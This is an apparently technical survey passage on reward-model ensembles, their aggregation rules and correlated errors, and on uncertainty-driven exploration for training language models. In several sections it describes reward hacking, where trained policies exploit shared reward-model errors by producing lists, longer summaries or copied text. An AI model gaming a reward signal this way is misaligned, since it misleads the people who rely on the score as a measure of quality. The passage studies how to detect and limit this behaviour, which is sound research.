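Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the suspicion about shared pretraining in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

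Before combining the models, Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with the arbitrary offset in Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose one member scores two answers 11 and 10, and another scores them 0 and 3. The minimum for each answer is then the second member's score, so the first member's preference has no effect. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero, which removes most of the arbitrariness in the offset.

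They measured how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble of five that did not. The separately pretrained ensembles also led to the least overoptimisation under PPO. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it might have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a language model not trained on those comparisons also favoured ensembles, but showed more reward hacking.

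Some errors survived in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became very short and left out numbers. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so combining their scores could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move a policy far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

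Later work has mostly looked for methods that need less computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to one trained reward model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train one reward model with eight internal variants of its layers, then merge the variants by averaging their weights. With four or six variants active per word during training, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores under PPO than four-member ensembles with any of Coste's three rules. The gold score still fell after its peak. Their gold model had trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so the test would not reveal errors from those comparisons.

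### One expression for three rules

The three aggregation rules look like unrelated choices. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all of them from one robust objective. They treat the reward of an answer as a distribution $p(r)$, which an ensemble approximates by giving each member's score equal weight. An imaginary opponent may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$, but pays a price for moving away from it. The answer is then worth

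$$\tilde r=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

This is a *distributionally robust* objective. The uncertainty sets used for simulators had a hard edge, whereas here the opponent can choose any distribution over the members' scores at a cost. The best choice for the opponent is $Q(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting it back gives

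$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ is too expensive and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free and the result is the minimum. In between, the expression expands into

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance and $\kappa_3$ measures skew. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For a normal distribution this is exact, because all the later terms are zero.

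Suppose four reward models each give answer A a score of 2, and give answer B scores of 4, 4, 4 and −2. Answer A has a value of 2 under every rule. The table shows the value of B under each rule, given that its scores have a variance of 6.75.

| $\beta$ | Exact expression | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 2.16 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.88 |
| 0.5 | −1.31 | −4.25 |
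| Approaching 0 (minimum) | −2 | No lower limit |

At $\beta=10$, the opponent raises the weight of the −2 from 25% to 38%, and B still beats A. At $\beta=1$, the −2 has 99% of the weight and A wins. Under the exact expression, the winner changes from B to A as $\beta$ falls below about 7.6. At small $\beta$, the variance penalty puts B below −2, the lowest score any member gave it, although no reweighting of the four scores can produce an average that low.

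Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ here as in the KL penalty on the policy, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes, and their values can be far apart. One experiment by Coste and colleagues used a variance weight of 0.1 with a KL penalty of 0.01 or none. With a shared $\beta$, a KL penalty of 0.01 would imply a variance weight of 50, and answer B would then score −335. The exact expression at that $\beta$ is almost equal to the lowest reward in the ensemble, and using the lowest reward did work well for Coste and colleagues.

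The formula also requires the spread among members to have the right scale. If their standard deviation is half what it should be, the variance penalty is a quarter of the correct size. With only five members, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. Tuning $\lambda$ could correct the scale, as it did for the quadruped's penalty, but this isn't possible when theory sets the value of $\lambda$.

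Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged but penalise the policy more for changing its probabilities for answers with uncertain rewards. They do this by multiplying each answer's term in the KL penalty by the variance of its reward. In a toy problem with three possible answers, known variances and independent errors, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, and the weighted penalty cut this to 0.15%. They also trained 80 language-model policies with each method, and the results varied less from run to run with the weighted penalty.

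### How much five correlated judges are worth

None of these rules can correct an error that all the members share, because the rules use only the members' scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows how such errors limit an ensemble. The paper uses "judge" for any model that scores answers, including reward models.

Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer its true quality plus an error $e_j$. Each error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ over $J$ judges is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

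$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

Independent judges would give $\sigma^2/J$. The correlated ensemble is therefore worth

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth $5/3\approx1.67$. Twenty are worth 1.9, and no number is worth more than two, because $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$.

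To see what disagreement measures, split each error into a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j).$$

The part of the error that all judges share does not affect their disagreement. If the shared part and each judge's individual part both have a variance of 0.5, the average error of five judges has a variance of 0.6, and their expected disagreement is 0.4. Raising the variance of the shared part to 4 raises the variance of the average error to 4.1 but leaves the expected disagreement at 0.4.

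No statistic computed from the scores alone can identify an error that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models each give a score of 3 to an answer formatted as a list. The answer's quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with each model overrating lists by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the models err.

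Human labels can also cause errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier summariser that learned to copy the opening sentences of an article, apparently because hurried labellers had preferred copied summaries. Every reward model trained on those labels would probably learn the same preference, even if the models were pretrained differently.

### Searching for the shared error

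Averaging cancels much of the judges' independent error, so what remains in the average is mostly shared. As with a critic's highest-rated action, the highest-scoring answer then tends to be overrated. If the errors in the average have a variance of $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer among $K$ candidates is overrated by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

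on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Its true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average.

For the five judges above, with $v=0.6$, the limit on overrating is 0.9 for two candidates, 2.0 for 32 and 2.9 for a thousand. Five judges with the same individual variance but independent errors would have $v=0.2$ and a limit of 1.2 for 32 candidates. The limit grows slowly, but the judges' disagreement does not reveal the overrating. If errors are normally distributed, the differences between the judges' errors are independent of their average error, so the judges disagree no more about an answer chosen for a large shared error than about any other.

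These limits assume that the judges are equally reliable on every candidate. Training violates this assumption when it moves the policy into regions where the judges make larger errors, and Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to that case.

### What an outside check adds

An outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an *anchor*, can reveal the shared error. On a maths problem the anchor might be the known answer, and elsewhere it is often a stronger reward model from outside the ensemble. However, if the anchor has its own random error with variance $\tau^2$, that error appears in every judge's measured error, so the estimated shared variance is too large by exactly $\tau^2$.

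If the judges' average score is compared with a single noisy anchor, the anchor's noise inflates the estimated variance of the average's error. A second anchor with independent errors fixes this. The covariance between the average's differences from the two anchors estimates the variance of its true error, because the anchors' own errors average out. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

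In practice, the anchors used as outside checks may not be independent or even agree. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchor reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Anchors are thus least dependable on tasks with no exact answer, which is also where developers rely most on reward models.

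### Audits with real judges

In their first main audit, Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles drawn from five reward models in three families, with a separate reward model as the anchor. Four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The anchor's error would make the models look more correlated than they are, so the true number may be somewhat higher. With 32 candidate answers, going from one reward model to four reduced the overrating of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall in quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

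The second audit used exact answers to GSM8K problems, so its anchor was reliable. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab tested every possible ensemble of five judges. The table gives the share of 120 test problems for which each rule picked a correct answer from the 32.

| Rule | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
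| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Variance penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 10.8% |
| CARE, a method that models shared biases | 9.2% |

No rule was reliably better than the mean. The gap between 10.0% and 10.8% is a single problem. Using five judges raised the share by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so even the best rules failed on most of the problems they could have got right.

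Afrin and Shihab's audit doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that averaging the reward models' scores led to overoptimisation, while more cautious rules for combining them did not. Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 answers and used noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues searched at most 64 answers and, like the audit, found little difference between rules. The rule probably matters more under heavy optimisation. The audit also had little power to detect a difference between the rules, because its generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

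They also tried to compute a guarantee for this task without assuming normally distributed errors. With 80 calibration problems, the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### Does cautious training make later hacking worse?

Developers often train a language model on fixed comparisons first and then continue training it against a reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that keeping the first stage conservative makes the second less safe, even though the second then starts from familiar answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where higher values hold it closer to the original model. They then trained each version on maths problems against the mean score of three reward models, each fitted to its own resample of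 the data.

The measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward models' score had grown by more than the language model's accuracy, with both taken relative to their starting values.

| DPO $\beta$ | Damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the policy's range of answers, which leads it to find weaknesses in the reward models faster. Their measurements give this little support. After DPO, the three models had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one gained entropy in the second stage. Sahoo and colleagues also state in the main text that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but conclude the opposite in their appendix proof.

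The damage figures are also hard to interpret. The reward models' relative score was below the relative accuracy for most of the training, and the measure excludes those periods. For the least conservative model, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

A more basic problem is that $\beta$ also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage. The three versions therefore differed in both stages of training, so the results do not show that the first stage caused the damage. A clearer test would hold the second-stage penalty constant, repeat each run with several seeds, and use more values of $\beta$ and other model families.

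Even if the effect is real, it concerns a policy staying close to its starting model, which is a different kind of caution from penalising uncertain rewards. The second stage maximised the ensemble's mean reward, so the experiment did not test whether maximising the minimum or penalising variance would have prevented the damage.

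## Using uncertainty to explore when training language models

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to choose which answers people should compare next. Comparisons cost money, and many barely improve a reward model. Gleave and Irving tried choosing comparisons this way in 2022 and gained nothing. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since reported large savings with a different kind of network. Other groups have used disagreement to guide exploration on tasks where a program checks the answers.

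### One network with a random index

An *epistemic neural network* takes an extra input, the index $z$, which is drawn at random from a fixed distribution and carries no information about the task. Each value of $z$ makes the network a different function. The more the output for a given task input varies with $z$, the greater the network's epistemic uncertainty about that input. An ensemble is the simplest case. With ten members, $z$ is a number from 1 to 10 that selects one of them. The *epinet* that Chenreddy and Delage used for pessimistic critics uses a random vector as its index, so it has an unlimited number of members.

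Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an ensemble of ten small networks. Each read the last-layer output of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model whose weights stayed fixed, and predicted a reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The training loss was

$$\lambda\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert+\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_{(x,y,y')}-\log P_{\theta,z}(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big],$$

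where $y$ is the answer the rater preferred, $P_{\theta,z}$ is the Bradley–Terry probability under index $z$, and $\tilde\theta$ holds the random starting weights. The second term fits the labels under every index. The first pulls the weights back towards their starting values, which keeps the members different where labels are scarce. Its weight $\lambda$ falls in proportion to the number of labels collected.

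Joint predictions can show whether the index captures real uncertainty, which single predictions cannot do. In the earlier coin example, the two members that put the probability of heads at 0.01 and 0.99 assign two heads in a row an average probability of 0.49, while the two that both put it at 0.5 assign 0.25. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their network predicted single comparisons about as well as an ordinary reward model but did much better on joint predictions.

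### Which two answers to compare

In each round, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each of 32 prompts, and a simulated rater compared two answers per prompt. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four rules for choosing which two to compare. *Passive* exploration takes two random answers. *Boltzmann* exploration is more likely to take answers with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty. *Infomax* takes the pair for which the predicted choice varies most across indices. *Double Thompson sampling* draws an index and takes the best answer under it, then draws more indices until a different answer is best under one of them.

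Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate against Gemini Nano. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it also uses labels to compare poor answers with each other.

One prompt shows how uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time, but both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling at some point predicted that the second was better. Boltzmann exploration never corrected this prediction. Under double Thompson sampling, the confidence interval still included the possibility that the first answer was better, and further labels corrected the prediction.

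### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model along with the reward model. Both started from Gemma, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The reward model has an ordinary head $m_0$ and 100 pairs of extra heads. If $h$ is its internal representation of a prompt and answer, the reward under index $z$ is

$$r(x,y\mid z)=m_0(h)+p_z(h)+d_z(h),\qquad z=1,\dots,100.$$

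The heads $p_z$ stay fixed during training and act as randomised priors, like those of 2018. They replace regularisation towards the starting weights, which had given little or no benefit on DeepSea. All 100 trainable heads $d_z$ learn from every label, without resampling. The extra heads increase the parameter count by well under 5%. The language model trains on $m_0$ alone, so uncertainty affects only the choice of questions.

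For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. *Information-directed exploration* submits the pair with the largest

$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big[P_z(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

If every head assigns a pair a probability of 0.5, the variance across heads is zero, and the label would be random and uninformative. If half the heads assign 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the variance is 0.16, and a label is evidence for one half over the other.

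One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

The labels came from a simulator, which was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same simulator also scored the results. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000.

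The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, which collects every label on the original model's answers before changing the model. Part of the saving therefore comes from learning online. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that updates both models after every 64 labels and submits two of the 16 answers at random. Information-directed exploration did better than this version too, and that comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty fairly well. The reward heads also differ, but a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

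Online learning also needed a fix unrelated to uncertainty. The signal used to reinforce each answer is the answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half. Performance eventually collapsed with this signal, but adding a small positive constant to it prevented the collapse.

Information-directed exploration uses the infomax rule, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Double Thompson sampling might still be better, since none of the four algorithms in the 2026 comparison uses it. Infomax may suit the 2026 setting better than the 2024 one, where the candidate answers always came from the same fixed model. The language model now keeps improving, so its 16 candidates are increasingly answers worth choosing between.

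The simulator also follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes. Human raters may not, so the saving could be smaller with them.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

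to each method's win rate after $n$ labels and extended both curves. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels available for training.

Under this formula, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\,b/b'-1}$, where $b$ is the value for information-directed exploration and $b'$ is the value for offline training. A 10-fold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b/b'$ is about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but in the 2024 experiments every method's win rate appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models.

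### Comparisons that miss the point

Some exploration methods can waste labels for a very long time. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) analysed a method that favours answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a baseline, then draws both answers for comparison from the resulting policy.

In their example, answer A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. If A is the baseline, the policy favours B and C because their rewards relative to A are uncertain. It then keeps comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about how either compares with A. With at least 16% probability, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable objective for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

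Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified setting without prompts. Information-directed exploration instead measures uncertainty about the difference between two answers. It would tend to compare A with B, but only if A were among the 16 candidates.

### A bonus from the critic's heads

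*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* needs no raters because a program checks the answers. For example, a language model might write solutions to maths problems and receive a reward for each correct final answer. Training tends to narrow the model's solutions to a few familiar approaches. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to counter this by using disagreement between a critic's heads to encourage exploration, as in bootstrapped DQN.

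In PPO, a critic predicts the final reward after each token, which is a word or part of a word. A token's *advantage* $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than the critic expected, and training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely. Dai and colleagues gave the critic $K$ heads on a shared trunk and used their average as its prediction. They then added a bonus based on the heads' standard deviation $B_t$:

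$$A_t'=A_t+\omega\,\min\Big(\frac{|A_t|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B_t\Big).$$

They set $\kappa=3$ and $\alpha=0.5$ and kept the weight $\omega$ constant. If $\omega=1$ and a token has an advantage of 0.6, a spread of 0.1 adds a bonus of 0.05. A spread of 0.8 would add 0.4, but the cap limits the bonus to 0.2. If the advantage were −0.6, a spread of 0.8 would raise it to −0.4, so training would still discourage the token, but less strongly.

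The cap prevents the model from earning reward through novelty alone, but it also limits exploration. If the model fails every attempt at a problem and the critic has learned to expect failure, the advantages are close to zero, and so is the bonus, however much the heads disagree. The method therefore does little to help the model find a first reward, which is the problem DeepSea was designed to test.

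The table shows average scores on four maths benchmarks for a model with four billion parameters.

| Heads | Each head trained on half the data | Each head trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary PPO) | – | 46.5 |
| 2 | – | 46.6 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 48.1 | – |
| 16 | 48.6 | 48.4 |

Using four or more heads raised the average score by about 2 points, but the scores are noisy. On one benchmark, going from one head to two lowered the score from 86.6 to 83.2.

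### What makes the heads differ

Dai and colleagues justify the bonus by a link to visit counts. A classical count-based bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for a state visited $n$ times, so it falls from 0.5 after four visits to 0.1 after a hundred. They assume that values are linear in known features and that each head trains on a random fraction $\zeta$ of the data. With many heads and enough data, the spread then approaches

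$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the state's feature vector, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the rewards, and $\Lambda$ records how well the data cover each direction of the feature space. If every state has a feature of its own, the last factor is about $1/\sqrt n$.

The first factor is 1 when each head trains on half the data and 0 when every head trains on all of it. In the second case, all the heads have the same best fit, so the theorem predicts no spread. But the main runs with two and four heads used all the data, and resampling made almost no difference with four or sixteen heads. The link to visit counts therefore can't explain those results.

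Heads trained on the same data and targets can differ only because of their random starting weights, as in deep ensembles. If they behave like Young's linear models, their predictions could still differ more on unfamiliar text, but the size of the differences would depend on the scale of those weights.

The measured spread is consistent with either explanation. It fell steadily during training and was smaller on the training problems than on two other sets of problems.

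The gain may also come partly from averaging, because the mean of several heads can predict rewards better than one head. Dai and colleagues report no run that kept the heads but removed the bonus. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) supports the averaging explanation. In its experiments, a single small critic did worse than a full-sized one, but PPO guided by an ensemble of small critics outperformed ordinary PPO. The method also uses the critics' agreement to adjust the policy's loss, so these results do not isolate the effect of averaging either.

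### Training without a critic

Many language models now train without a critic, so they have no value heads to compare. The best-known method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and gives every token in answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

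Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. The developers wanted to save memory and keep training simple, and they found critics' value estimates unreliable. A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, also found that methods without a critic dominate research.

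Critics may still be worthwhile for long tasks. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. For agents working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO still did better at 512 attempts per update, and GRPO matched it only at 2,048. Developers who already train a critic for such agents could add heads to it with little extra compute.

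The case for critic heads is weaker in mathematics. In tests by Dai and colleagues, plain GRPO averaged 48.2 and PPO with sixteen heads averaged 48.6, although the two setups used different batch sizes and numbers of answers per problem. Adding a bonus for answers that the model itself considered improbable raised GRPO's average to 50.6 without a critic. This bonus measures surprise, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. The bonus helped only when its weight decreased during training; with a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2.

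### Counting with coin flips

Counts can provide a bonus without a critic, but a language model rarely writes the same solution twice. Dai and colleagues first tried grouping similar solutions by converting the model's internal representation of each one into a short binary code. Most solutions received the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained a *coin-flip network* to estimate the counts in *Count Counts*. Each time a state occurs, the computer flips a coin, and the network learns to predict the result as +1 or −1. Since the flips are random, its best prediction is their average for that state. After $n$ visits, the square of this average has an expected value of $1/n$. The square is always 1 after one visit, and after four flips of +1, +1, −1 and +1, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. They used 20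 coins at once to make the estimate less noisy.

The MERCI method starts from an unusual property of language generation. The next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token, so only the reward is uncertain. This holds when a model solves a maths problem, but not when it uses tools that can return unexpected results.

When the transitions are known, the uncertainty in each step's reward adds up along the answer, and the bonus should be the square root of the total variance. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the bonus is 10. Adding the standard deviations would give 100 and exaggerate the uncertainty of long answers. In practice, MERCI divides the total variance by the answer's length before taking the square root, so its bonus is closer to a per-step average than the bonus in the theory.

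MERCI keeps the bonus only for the most novel stretches of an answer and caps it at a fixed fraction of the advantage. A group in which every answer fails therefore gets no bonus. On a seven-billion-parameter maths model, adding MERCI to GRPO raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%, and adding it to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, raised accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%.

MERCI also improved a model that writes database queries, but training still reduced the variety of the model's answers. On a set of unfamiliar databases, it raised the share of queries that were right at the first attempt from 74.7% to 78.0%. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 94.6% of these tasks at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO reduced that to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it only to 85.6%.

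Other groups have tried similar bonuses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several, including rewards for unfamiliar final answers and for novel internal representations. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses coin-flip counts instead of ordinary visit counts to guide a tree search through possible lines of reasoning.

### Keeping novelty out of the final model

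Novelty bonuses can damage the model trained with them. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, measured novelty with *random network distillation*, in which one small network learns to imitate another with fixed random weights. The first network's error stays high on unfamiliar inputs. They gave the bonus only to correct answers, because otherwise a model could earn it by writing unfamiliar nonsense.

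Even so, adding the bonus to DAPO lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 45.6% to 45.1%. Its scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions also fell below those of the original model. A maths reward covers only a small part of what a language model can do, so training on it does not detect or repair damage to other abilities.

Punjwani and Goldblum therefore trained two kinds of model. An *explorer* receives the bonus, and a *student* copies the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem, with at most 500 solutions per round. The student then trains on correctness alone. After one round, the small model scored 48.9%, while DAPO scored 47.3% with four times as many updates. Using several explorers and repeated rounds raised the score to 51.8% within the original number of updates. Replacing the novelty measure with either of two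 others lowered average accuracy by at most 1.6 points and still beat DAPO, so giving the bonus to a separate model mattered more than the choice of measure.

These results conflict with the gains Dai and Zhang reported from adding a bonus directly. Both of their methods cap the bonus relative to the advantage. They also started from models with less training in reasoning, which may have gained more from exploration. Their main tests covered only mathematics and, for MERCI, database queries, so the tests would not have revealed damage to other abilities.

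### Sampling the policy's weights

The critic bonus, the coin-flip bonus and the explorer's bonus give a model little or no guidance on problems it always fails. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, tried to make such failures rarer by adding noise to the model's weights while it writes solutions:

$$\hat\theta=m+\sigma\odot\varepsilon .$$

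Here $m$ holds the learned weights, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets a separate noise level for each weight. Training adjusts these levels, giving less noise to weights where the loss curves sharply. The usual way to vary a model's answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely but never changes how the tokens rank by probability, while changing the weights can change which token is most likely.

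In the best version, the weights are sampled four times, each sample is used to generate four solutions to a problem, and GRPO compares all 16. This generally left fewer problems on which every solution received the same reward. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 42.99 to 44.04 for one model with seven billion parameters and from 45.37 to 46.88 for another. The first gain is about 1.5 times its standard error and the second nearly three times, but these standard errors come from repeatedly sampling answers, so they don't include variation between training runs.

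Using a single draw for all the solutions in an update was less effective. It scored 42.73 on the first model, slightly below GRPO, and 46.19 on the second. With four draws, GRPO can compare solutions from different policies on the same problem, whereas a single draw can perform poorly on the whole batch.

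## Building an ensemble from pretrained language models

Adding noise to a language model's weights yields several slightly different models from one training run. Separately pretrained models differ more, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models made better ensembles of reward models. However, few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. The table compares four cheaper sources of ensemble members.

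| Source of members | What varies | What stays shared | Cost | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers from one model | Random choice of words | Weights and prompt | One generation per answer | Spread of one learned distribution |
| Varied prompts | Wording or examples in the prompt | Weights | One generation per prompt | Sensitivity to the prompt |
| Small adapters on one base model | A small trained addition to the weights | Pretrained weights | Several short training runs | Uncertainty left by fine-tuning |
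| Models from different developers | Data, design and training | Much of the public text they learn from | Running several models | Differences between available models |

### Ten answers from one model

Answers sampled repeatedly from one language model can disagree, like members of an ensemble, but they all come from the same weights, so they show only the spread of one learned distribution. An ensemble whose members are trained on resampled data shows how much that distribution would change if the data had been different.

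Suppose three web pages mention when a village was founded, two giving 1840 and one 1860, and a model learns these frequencies. About two thirds of its answers will be 1840. The proportion would be the same with 300 pages, 200 of them giving 1840. Training models on different resamples of the pages distinguishes the two cases. Across these models, the probability assigned to 1840 has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points with three pages and 2.7 with 300.

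In the entropy formula for ensembles, ten copies of one model have an epistemic part of exactly zero. Their sampled answers can still reveal ignorance, because a model that can't tell which answer is right often spreads its probability over several. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give an identity for a perfectly calibrated model with prediction $q_X$ for context $X$ and next token $Y$:

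$$\mathbb{E}\,H(q_X)=H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid q_X).$$

The first term on the right is the randomness of language. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the information in the context that the model fails to use. A factual question usually has one right answer, so most of the randomness in the first term comes from the different ways to phrase it. A measure that ignored phrasing would therefore mostly capture epistemic uncertainty.

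Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed such a measure, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes, the method is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. A second language model judges whether two answers imply each other, in which case they belong to the same group. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, a group's probability is its share of the sampled answers.

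One of Farquhar's examples is a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If seven of ten answers named G12C and three named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.88 bits. If all ten were worded differently, the entropy over exact wordings would be 3.32 bits, even if they all named the same protein.

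Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure with ten answers per question on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping can be too strict. For example, the method treated answers that gave a full launch date as conflicting with answers that gave only the year.

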